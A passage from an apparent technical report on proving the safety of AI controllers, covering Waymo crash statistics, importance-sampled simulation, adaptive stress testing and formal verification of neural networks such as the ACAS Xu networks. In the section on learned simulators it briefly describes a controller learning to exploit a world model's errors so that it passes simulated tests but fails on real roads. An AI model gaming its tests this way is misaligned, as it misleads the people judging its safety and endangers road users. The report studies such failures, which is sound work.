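Vehicles in fatal crashes would be a better unit here too, since a fatal pile-up then counts once for each driver involved. Smith's 2012 estimate, which used that unit, implies about 1.5 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number is 4.2 instead of 3.0, and the interval runs from 94% lower to 74% higher. Neither national rate is a proper benchmark for surface streets in these five cities, but a better benchmark would not make the interval much narrower. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths, and doesn't report them separately.

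Counting only the deaths that a Waymo caused would make the comparison with the national rate unfair, because the national rate includes deaths in which the surviving driver did nothing wrong. Waymos may well have caused none. With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate. But if half of human drivers' involvement in fatal crashes were blameless, the fair benchmark would be half the national rate, and Waymo would need twice as many miles without causing a death to bring the upper limit down to it.

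The 95% fall in serious crashes does not mean that deaths have fallen as much. If they had, the chance of two fatal crashes by June 2026 would have been 1% or 2%, depending on which of the two national rates one uses. A likelier explanation is that many of the remaining fatal crashes begin with somebody else's mistake, and a safer driver can prevent fewer of those crashes.

The table sets the record against the distances from the RAND report and from the exact tests.

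| What the test would show, at 95% confidence | Miles required | Waymo's 271.3 million miles as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% fewer injuries | 8.2 million | 33 times the requirement |
| 20% fewer injuries | 161 million | 1.7 times |
| Death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 99%, but with two deaths |
| 80% fewer deaths, with two deaths allowed | 578 million | 47% |
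| 20% fewer deaths | 12.9 billion | 2% |

Waymo has now driven the distances that looked impractical in 2016 for injuries, and the answer there is clear, but it hasn't yet driven enough miles to settle the question for deaths. If the company had committed in advance to the test that allows two deaths, the Dallas crash would have made it fail, whoever was to blame. A test that allows three deaths would need about 711 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in the second half of 2028, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

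### Learning from near misses

Because deaths are too rare to count, researchers have looked for more common events that might predict them. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which Virginia Tech researchers published in 2006, instruments in ordinary people's cars recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes over about 2 million miles. At 95% confidence, these counts give the crash rate to within 24% and the near-crash rate to within 7%, but predicting crashes from near-crashes is harder than measuring either rate.

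The simplest way to estimate serious crashes from injury crashes is to assume a fixed ratio between them, but the estimate can be wrong. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 18 injury crashes for each serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about 10 serious crashes, whereas it had 3. The ratio overestimates serious crashes here, but it could underestimate them for another system.

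Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, replaces the fixed ratio with a curve. Suppose the car's sensors record how many seconds it had to spare in each close encounter. Call anything under one second a near miss, and let z be the shortfall, so that a near miss with 0.7 seconds to spare has z = 0.3 and a crash has z = 1. For a wide range of random quantities, the shortfalls beyond a strict enough threshold approximately follow

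P(shortfall greater than z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the typical size of the shortfall, and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as the shortfall grows. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ). Fitting σ and ξ to the near misses gives an estimate of the chance that z reaches 1, even if no crash has happened.

An invented example shows how much the crash rate depends on ξ. Suppose a car has 1,000 near misses per million miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. If ξ is zero, a near miss becomes a crash with probability e^-10, and the car crashes once in 22 million miles. If ξ is 0.1, it crashes about once in a million miles. If ξ is −0.1, the curve reaches zero at z = 1 and the car never crashes. Data on 400 near misses would fix ξ only to within about 0.1 either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish these three cases.

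A fleet of Waymo's size could record far more near misses than that and make the random error small. But near misses and crashes may not have the same causes. A car that sees pedestrians but brakes a little late will have many near misses for each collision, and the curve will describe it well. A network that fails to recognize one rare kind of obstacle may have very few near misses before it hits one at full speed. Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate would not by itself give a death rate, because most crashes kill nobody.

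### Gaps in the record

Waymo changed its software many times over these 271.3 million miles, and its comparison pools all the versions. Comparing two of its data releases gives some idea of how the recent versions perform. In June 2026 Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes through March, a 94% reduction, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The count was still 3 at the end of June, after about 50 million more miles in which human drivers would have had about 8. At the human rate, the chance of no serious crash in those three months would be about 0.03%. Police reports are most likely to be missing for recent crashes, so the count may rise. Still, it is fairly good evidence that the safety record isn't due only to older software.

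Other companies have published far less. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Reyes counts 1,434 crashes of automated vehicles from June 2025 through July 2026, of which 1,200 involved a Waymo. Without the other fleets' mileage, we can't tell whether Waymo crashes more often per mile than its rivals or just drives more. Understanding AI adds that Tesla removes the description of what happened from its crash reports. The Chinese company Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but China publishes no crash data for them.

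IIHS also criticizes the quality of the federal data. Until the rules were amended in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that no human driver would report. Waymo (2025) dates the change to June of that year, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that month may only reflect the new rules. IIHS concludes that the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars as it happens.

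Miles driven with a safety driver on board cannot show how often the controller would crash on its own. According to the California State Assembly, companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, and fewer than half were driverless. Safety drivers prevent some crashes, and nobody can be sure how many. They also occasionally cause crashes. In January 2026 in Atlanta, a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the wheel, which stopped the car from steering itself, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

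Cars in the same fleet can also have the same fault. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that when Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in 2026 because they might drive into flooded roads, regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Salako and Zhao's model allows for clustered failures like these.

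All of this evidence came after the cars had begun carrying the public. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. An early study, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. That is 3 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. The difference was enough to show a benefit for injuries, but the service had been running for three years by then. The IIHS study came out in July 2026 and covered driving only to the end of 2024. Waymo describes its crash data as a check after the fact and bases the decision to release new software on a safety case.

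The same sequence has occurred on freeways. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The company still has too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers. In April 2026 several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that it then recalled all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system. The incidents continued after freeway service resumed. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving in every city. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes was measured on surface streets, where cars seldom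 meet a closed lane at 65 mph.

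## Simulation and accelerated testing

In a simulator, developers can run a learned controller through a freeway construction zone thousands of times before it drives through a real one. The runs hurt nobody, and only computing power limits how many a company can do. In February, Waymo (2026) reported billions of virtual miles, several times the 275 million required by RAND's shortest test for deaths. How useful those miles are as evidence of safety depends on whether the simulator behaves like the real world and produces dangers as often as real roads do.

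### What plain simulation costs

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws the traffic and starting positions for each run at random, matching how often they occur in reality, and counts the failures. Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but just as many are needed. For a limit of 10^-9 per run, it takes 3 billion runs without a failure to show that the limit is met, or 96 billion runs to produce the 96 failures needed to estimate the failure rate to within 20%.

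In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck through one simulated manoeuvre 2,000 times. This took 26 hours on a cloud machine that rents for $1.20 an hour. At that speed and price, 3 billion runs would take about 4,500 machine-years and cost $47 million. A large company could pay that once, but could hardly do so for every software update.

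Engineers can save a lot by skipping the uneventful hours. A collision-avoidance system matters only when another aircraft is near, so they simulate encounters and use

failures per hour = encounters per hour × chance of failure per encounter

If an aircraft had one close encounter every 1,000 hours (an invented figure), a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour would allow one failure in a million encounters. Three million runs without a failure would be enough. But if encounters really happened every 100 hours, the true hourly failure rate would be ten times the calculated one.

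### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling goes further by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for it. Suppose a simulated car meets a hard cut-in, where another car swerves in just ahead, on one trip in 10,000. It crashes in 2% of those cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is

0.0001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^-6 per trip

and plain simulation would need 48 million trips to produce 96 crashes. With importance sampling, the test goes like this:

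1. Put a hard cut-in on half of the trips instead of one in 10,000.
2. Run 10,000 trips. About 5,000 have a cut-in and about 100 end in a crash. The raw crash rate is 1%, which is 5,000 times too high.
3. Give each crash a weight equal to the natural frequency of its situation divided by the frequency in the test. Here that is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of trips: 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 2 × 10^-6.

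The answer is right to within about 20%, after 10,000 trips instead of 48 million.

In general, let p(x) be the natural probability of situation x, q(x) its probability in the test, and C(x) the chance of a crash in it. The average result of the weighted test is

Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × C(x) = Σ p(x) × C(x)

The q's cancel, leaving the true crash rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repeats, as long as the test gives every situation that can cause a crash some chance of occurring.

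Even when that condition is met, the estimate can be wrong. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains that the method can fail when the test distribution covers some kinds of failure poorly. Suppose the same car also hits half of the pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, which happens on one trip in 100,000. These crashes add 5 × 10^-6 to the crash rate, bringing the true rate to 7 × 10^-6. If the engineers didn't think of pedestrians and left them at their natural frequency, a test of 10,000 trips would have a 95% chance of producing no pedestrian crash. The estimate would then be about 2 × 10^-6, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

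The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that the average of all such tests is correct, but a developer usually runs only one. About one test in 40 would include a pedestrian crash with a weight of 2 and give an answer nearly 30 times too high.

### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Aviation engineers have tested collision-avoidance systems on simulated encounters since the 1980s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes this testing for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, is the successor to TCAS, which they must carry today. ACAS Xa looks up its advice in a table, but the same kind of simulator can test a neural network because it needs only the advice.

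The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close to each other. For the models behind ACAS X, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted probabilities to the positions, speeds and turns, keeping the links between them, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at high altitude. One part of the model generates a starting position and the other moves the aircraft forward step by step, so engineers can generate as many new encounters as they like.

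A run counts as a failure if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is called a near mid-air collision. By the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite, fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce FAA results for a prototype of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters:

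| Encounters in the set | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 6.0 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

If every encounter counts equally, the largest set produced about 33,000 near mid-air collisions with TCAS and 27,000 with ACAS Xa. Chance could then shift the 17% by little more than one percentage point, so the difference between 17% and 54% comes from the choice of encounters. ACAS Xa did better on all three sets, which is good evidence that it is safer than TCAS. How much safer it is in service depends on which set is most like real traffic.

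Developers also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. Even with no near mid-air collisions, 279 typical encounters could show only that the chance of one is below about 1% per encounter. These encounters were not typical, because the scripts kept the aircraft safely apart. The flights did let engineers compare the simulators with real measurements and correct them. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, and the trial showed that the alerts and the tracking software still needed changes.

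### Searching for the likeliest failure

Designers also want to know how a system fails, so that they can fix it. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues tried on prototypes of ACAS X, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely route to a failure. The search program controls the events that the simulator would otherwise choose at random, such as how the pilots fly before they receive any advice. At each step, the program adds the logarithm of the chosen event's probability to its score, so less probable events lower the score more. A run that ends without a failure also loses points, and it loses more the farther apart the aircraft stayed. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the failure with the highest score is the most probable one that the search has found.

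From 100 starting situations, the search found 18 near mid-air collisions, while plain simulation found none in the same computing time. In one of the 18, a pilot took five seconds to respond, and the aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when the climb began. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near mid-air collisions from 100 starting situations. In some of these, the aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and all ended up with the same instruction, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

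The 18% is not a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered each one towards a collision. A search that found no collision did not show that the system was safe either, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no collision was possible or the program had missed one. Researchers call this kind of search falsification, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that it usually covers only a limited part of the possible failures.

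In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used the method on a network that steers a taxiing Cessna. Once a second, the network receives a greyscale image, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, from a camera on the right wing. In 400 ordinary simulations under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre of the taxiway after 20 seconds. By the rule of three, this puts the chance of failure under those conditions below 0.75%.

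The search then altered the images, changing the brightness of every pixel by up to a fixed share of the full range at each step. A formal verification tool worked out which change would turn the aircraft most. With changes of up to 2.7%, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it steered the aircraft more than 10 metres off centre in 26 steps. At 3.5%, it found a less obvious method, turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. When Julian and colleagues instead tried 5,000 random alterations at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres off centre.

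Julian and colleagues traced the weakness to the gaps in the dashed centreline, a finding a designer could act on. Runs that crossed the line at a gap reached the edge of the taxiway, while the others stayed on the taxiway. But they did not establish how often skid marks or puddles would alter an image in this way. They assumed that small changes are more likely than large ones, and left a comparison with a real aircraft for later.

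### Accelerated tests for driverless cars

The best-known road study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), applies importance sampling to simulated traffic based on recordings of real drivers. Most of the simulated cars drive normally, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in.

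Each time step of a run gives a ratio, the natural probability of the other cars' manoeuvres divided by their probability in the test, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If every car behaved unusually all the time, thousands of these ratios would multiply together and the weights would vary too much to be useful. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), by the same group, showed that changing only a few manoeuvres avoids this. "Dense" refers to training the network only on the dangerous moments and discarding the uneventful ones, which made up more than 99% of the total.

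In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, took 190 million ordinary tests but about 91,000 accelerated ones, a speed-up of 2,100 times. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated tests, 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weights corrected the estimate for this increase. For trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up was 940 times.

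Feng and colleagues claim to speed up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times. The higher figure comes from test tracks, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic. At one track they needed 156 tests instead of an estimated 25 million.

Their check of the method was fairly rough. At the rate they report, their 234 million ordinary tests would have included only about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the ordinary crash rate to within about a third. A more important limit is that by "unbiased" they mean the accelerated tests agree on average with their own simulated traffic, which may or may not match real roads. They varied the other vehicles and the road layout, two of the six layers in a scheme they cite for describing driving situations. They left out weather and temporary changes to the road, so their test would have had no construction zones.

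Members of the same group now propose that an independent body test driverless cars before large-scale use. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine accelerated traffic with scenario-based testing. Like a driving test, the scenario-based testing puts the car through a fixed list of situations, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road, at several levels of difficulty. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they tried both methods on Autoware, an open-source driving system.

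Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It failed the scenario where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, crashing in 79% of cases, and the unprotected left turn, crashing in 3%. In the accelerated traffic, its estimated crash rate was one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

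The 14 scenarios cover the types of crash that account for 63% of those reported in the surrounding county. Passing them all would show that a car can handle those cases, but estimating its crash rate also requires knowing how often each situation arises and how often the car fails in it. Autoware's estimated crash rate is convincing largely because it is so high. Even if the simulator were wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware would still be far worse than a human driver. For a car with a crash rate close to a human's, the same error would determine whether it appeared safer or more dangerous.

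The crash rate in a search for failures can be far from the system's failure rate, as Warner and colleagues' tests of a simulated truck show. In the tests, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the simulator added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs of plain simulation, which puts its failure probability below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing made it crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a search based on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, made it crash in 3.1%. The truck's software and the basic manoeuvre were the same throughout, so the two crash rates mostly measure how well each search finds crashes.

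The diffusion search found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and required sensor errors that were less improbable. Warner and colleagues judged five of its nine collisions to be the planner's fault and the other four to be physically unavoidable by the end. They assumed a bell curve of errors that widens with distance, as a limit that an acceptable sensor should stay within, and did not measure the errors of a real sensor.

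### Learned simulators

The newest simulators are neural networks called world models, which take recent sensor data and the car's next action and generate what the sensors would pick up next. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and uses it to create situations that its cars have never met, such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo doesn't say in its description how often such events happen or how closely the car's behaviour in the simulator matches its behaviour on the road. It still had to recall its cars that year over flooded roads, so being able to simulate a flood evidently doesn't ensure that the cars will handle one safely.

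Other developers have begun to compare world models with reality. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of a driving network in both a world model and real vehicles. In the two examples given, hazardous lane changes and late braking, the simulator ranked the versions in the same order as the road tests, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A simulator can also rank versions perfectly and still greatly misestimate how often each one fails.

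*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measures a narrower part of the gap. Its developers passed real camera frames through their simulator's image processing and compared the resulting driving plans with those from the original frames. After four seconds, the planned positions differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same on 99.0% of frames. These results are encouraging for everyday driving, but a median doesn't measure the worst cases, and the comparison doesn't test whether simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones. *X-World 1.6* (2026) mentions favourable impressions from the company's road testers but gives no road-test figures.

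A controller trained inside a world model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns. It then does well in the simulator but badly on the road. If the developer uses the same world model for the safety test, the test will probably miss the problem.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

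Even with perfect physics and perfect images, a simulator needs to be told how often each situation occurs. The failure rate is

Σ (frequency of the situation × chance of failure in it)

so an error in a frequency passes straight into the answer. In the earlier example, the engineers assumed a hard cut-in on one trip in 10,000. If the real figure is one in 2,000, the true crash rate is 10^-5, but the test still reports 2 × 10^-6, give or take 20%. More runs would only narrow the margin around the wrong number.

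A simulator's error in how often conditions occur can be larger for combinations of conditions. If two conditions each occur on 1% of miles and always occur together, a simulator that draws them independently makes the combination 100 times too rare.

One way to check a simulator is to compare how often its human drivers crash with how often real ones do. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The agreement is partly built in, because Liu and colleagues used crash statistics to set how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, assuming that crashes rise in proportion to mistakes. Matching the total crash rate also doesn't show that each kind of mistake has the right frequency, which matters because a driverless car may handle some kinds well and others badly.

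Measuring how often an event occurs still takes real miles. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about 27 times in Waymo's 271.3 million, which gives its frequency to within about 38%. These miles are easier to accumulate than test miles because any car with good sensors can collect them, including one with a human driver, and the count doesn't have to restart whenever the software changes.

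Developers of road vehicles can tolerate missing some of the rarest events. An event that happened once in a billion miles and always killed someone would add only about a tenth to the death rate for human driving, although many different events of this kind would add up. The limit for aircraft is much stricter. An event that happens once in a billion flight hours and always causes a catastrophe is enough to reach the limit for a failure condition. Katz and colleagues put the world's jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so such an event would occur about once every 13 years and would probably not appear in nine months of radar tracks.

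There is even less data on new kinds of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues say that modellers must then rely on expert knowledge. Even for airliners, some of the assumptions about people are questionable. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots always follow the system's advice after a fixed delay. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of conflicting advice from TCAS. A simulator whose pilots always comply cannot reproduce that accident, however many encounters it runs.

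## Formal verification of neural networks in the control loop

A simulator tests one situation at a time, so even billions of runs leave gaps between the situations it has tried. Formal verification covers the gaps as well. It is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For a network N, the property usually has the form

if x is in P, then N(x) is in Q

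where P is a set of inputs and Q is the set of acceptable outputs. For a collision-avoidance network, P might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Q every piece of advice except "carry on". A program called a verifier searches for an input in P that gives an output outside Q. It may find one, which engineers call a counterexample, or prove that none exists. It may also run out of time and settle nothing.

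### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network corrects a car's steering. Its input x is how far the car has drifted, from 0 to 1 metre, and its output y is the strength of the correction. It has two hidden nodes (nodes between the input and the output), a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Testing x = 0.3 and x = 0.8 gives y = 0.3 and y = 0.5, both under the limit, but these two tests don't rule out a y above 0.6 for inputs in between.

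The simplest method, interval bounds, puts the whole range of x through the network at once. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 1, and b is between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible y is then 1 − 0 = 1, and the smallest is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.6, because the method ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same x. For y to be 1, a would have to be 1 while b was 0, but a is 1 only when x is 1, and then b is 0.5.

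Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. Node b gives zero when x is below 0.5 and a positive number when x is above it:

- If x is at most 0.5, then b = 0 and a is at most 0.5, so y is between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

So y never exceeds 0.5, which completes the proof. Once a case fixes each node as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and exact algebra is easy.

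A verifier can also skip the algebra and cut the input range into smaller and smaller pieces. For a piece of width w above x = 0.5, interval bounds give y ≤ 0.5 + w. Cutting that half of the range into eight pieces makes w 0.0625 and the bound 0.5625, which is good enough. But with five inputs, cutting each range into eight makes 32,768 pieces, and a camera image has far more inputs. Case splitting has a similar problem, since n nodes can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 nodes.

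### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Until 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only networks with perhaps 10 or 20 hidden nodes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden nodes in six layers.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts by allowing values that violate a node's rule, such as an input of 0 with an output of 0.5, and then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a node only after repairing that node five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each node, and after splitting on about a tenth of the nodes it could often settle the rest without further splits. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best of five general-purpose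 solvers solved three with a limit of four hours per problem.

The harder questions took much longer. These are seven of the ten safety-related properties that Guy Katz and colleagues tried:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time for the finished queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "carry on" scores well enough | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 | 110 hours |
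| In similar conditions, "carry on" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "carry on" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all 42 | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is to turn hard right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a hard turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
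| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the advice is that or "carry on" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

All ten properties together took about ten days of computing, not counting the queries that ran out of time.

The counterexample in the bottom row revealed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For the 35 networks in the second row, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the engineers had written down the wrong property. These networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "carry on" last even when the other aircraft is far away.

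Guy Katz and colleagues also checked whether small errors in the five inputs could change the advice. A network is called locally robust at a particular encounter if small errors cannot change its advice there. They proved local robustness for some encounters and sizes of error, with proofs taking from about a second to four hours. Proving robustness for all encounters at once was feasible only for small networks.

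The long running times are not just a matter of clumsy programming. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, by showing that a verifier could be made to solve 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If q1, q2 and q3 are the truth values of a clause's three parts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then a small network can compute

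y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. For a list of m clauses, one adds up the m outputs and asks the verifier whether the total can ever reach m. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem too, and nobody has found a method whose running time is sure to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier.

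### What current tools can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest, which tested 13 tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The problems were grouped into 30 sets, up from 25 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 queries and a total time limit of six hours. That averages less than two minutes per query, whereas Reluplex often needed hours.

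The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two ideas from the hand-worked example, bounds and case splitting, and runs them on graphics processors. Its bounds are tighter than plain intervals because they track how each node depends on the earlier ones. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, is AI-written. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any verifier can have bugs, so the contest gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

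The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Each of the 18 problems for this network is to determine whether slightly changing some or all of the pixels in one photograph could change its label. None of them covers whether the network recognizes every picture of a given object, so verification is further from handling a car's vision system than the network's size suggests. Some designs are also much harder to verify than others. For vision transformers, a popular kind of image network, the contest uses versions cut down to two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, which label only about 60% of their test images correctly. The contest sets problems for networks of these sizes, but the tools do not necessarily solve them.

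A new version of the contest's language for writing properties, introduced in 2026, lets a single property refer to two networks. After a software update, a developer could, in principle, check whether the retrained network ever gives different advice from the old one in some range of encounters. This would test part of the claim that the update did no harm.

### From one decision to a whole flight

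The proofs so far concern single decisions, but a controller steers in a closed loop. Reachability analysis follows that loop forward in time:

1. Draw a box around all the possible starting states, meaning positions, speeds and headings.
2. Find every output that the network could give for a state in the box.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every state that the vehicle could reach by the next decision, and draw a new box around those.
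4. Repeat until the end of the flight. If no box ever touches an unsafe state, no flight in the model can reach one.

The boxes never fit exactly, so each contains some states that the vehicle could not reach. The next step treats those states as reachable and adds more unreachable ones. If every step makes the box 10% wider than it should be, it is 6.7 times too wide after 20 steps and nearly 14,000 times too wide after 100. The box may soon include a collision that could not happen.

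Clavière and colleagues limited this growth by dividing the starting states of their 20-second ACAS Xu encounters into 198,764 small boxes and following each one separately. When they could not prove a box safe, they split it again, into as many as 64 pieces. After 12 days of computing, they had proved that the aircraft would not collide from 90.3% of the starting states. The analysis did not show whether the other 9.7% were dangerous or only hard to prove safe. When the other aircraft approached from the left or right, the proved share fell to about 75%. They suggest using these results in flight, so that a more robust controller takes over whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

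ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, show how much such a percentage can depend on the method of proof. They studied an aircraft that taxis by camera, much like the one that adaptive stress testing steered off course in simulation. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and worked out which cells could lead to which. Then they traced paths backwards from the edge of the runway to find the cells from which the aircraft could never leave the runway.

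| How often the controller steers | Share of states proved safe |
|---|---|
| Once a second | 90% |
| Twice a second | 89% |
| 10 times a second | 76% |
| 100 times a second | 0% |
| Continuously, with a new method of proof | 84% |

The proved share falls to zero even though steering more often usually makes an aircraft easier to control. At 100 decisions a second, the aircraft rolls only 5 centimetres between decisions, much less than the width of a cell. But if it could cross into the next cell at all, the analysis must assume that it could be anywhere in that cell, including the far edge. The analysis therefore allows the aircraft to drift sideways by a whole cell at every step. The 0% shows that the method failed, but it does not measure how well the controller steers.

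The new method replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error, which existing software for continuous motion can handle. The proved share of 84% is valid only if those margins are wide enough. For about 80% of the cells, two leading verifiers could neither confirm nor refute that the margin was wide enough, even though one of them was allowed up to 12 hours per cell. In the rest, they found a few errors about 5% larger than the margin. Widening all the margins by 10% lowered the proved share only to 83%, but most of the margins remain unconfirmed. Sixty such queries are now part of the annual contest.

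A vehicle's motion can be harder to analyse than its neural network. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a design for a drone a few centimetres across that glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its network has only 11 hidden nodes, but the airflow equations were too complicated for the reachability software, so the researchers had to simplify them. Even then, the boxes used to bound the drone's possible states tended to grow rapidly. To get an answer, the researchers let only the starting height vary, fixed the other five starting values, and calculated the motion in steps of a hundredth of a second. Some runs took more than eight hours.

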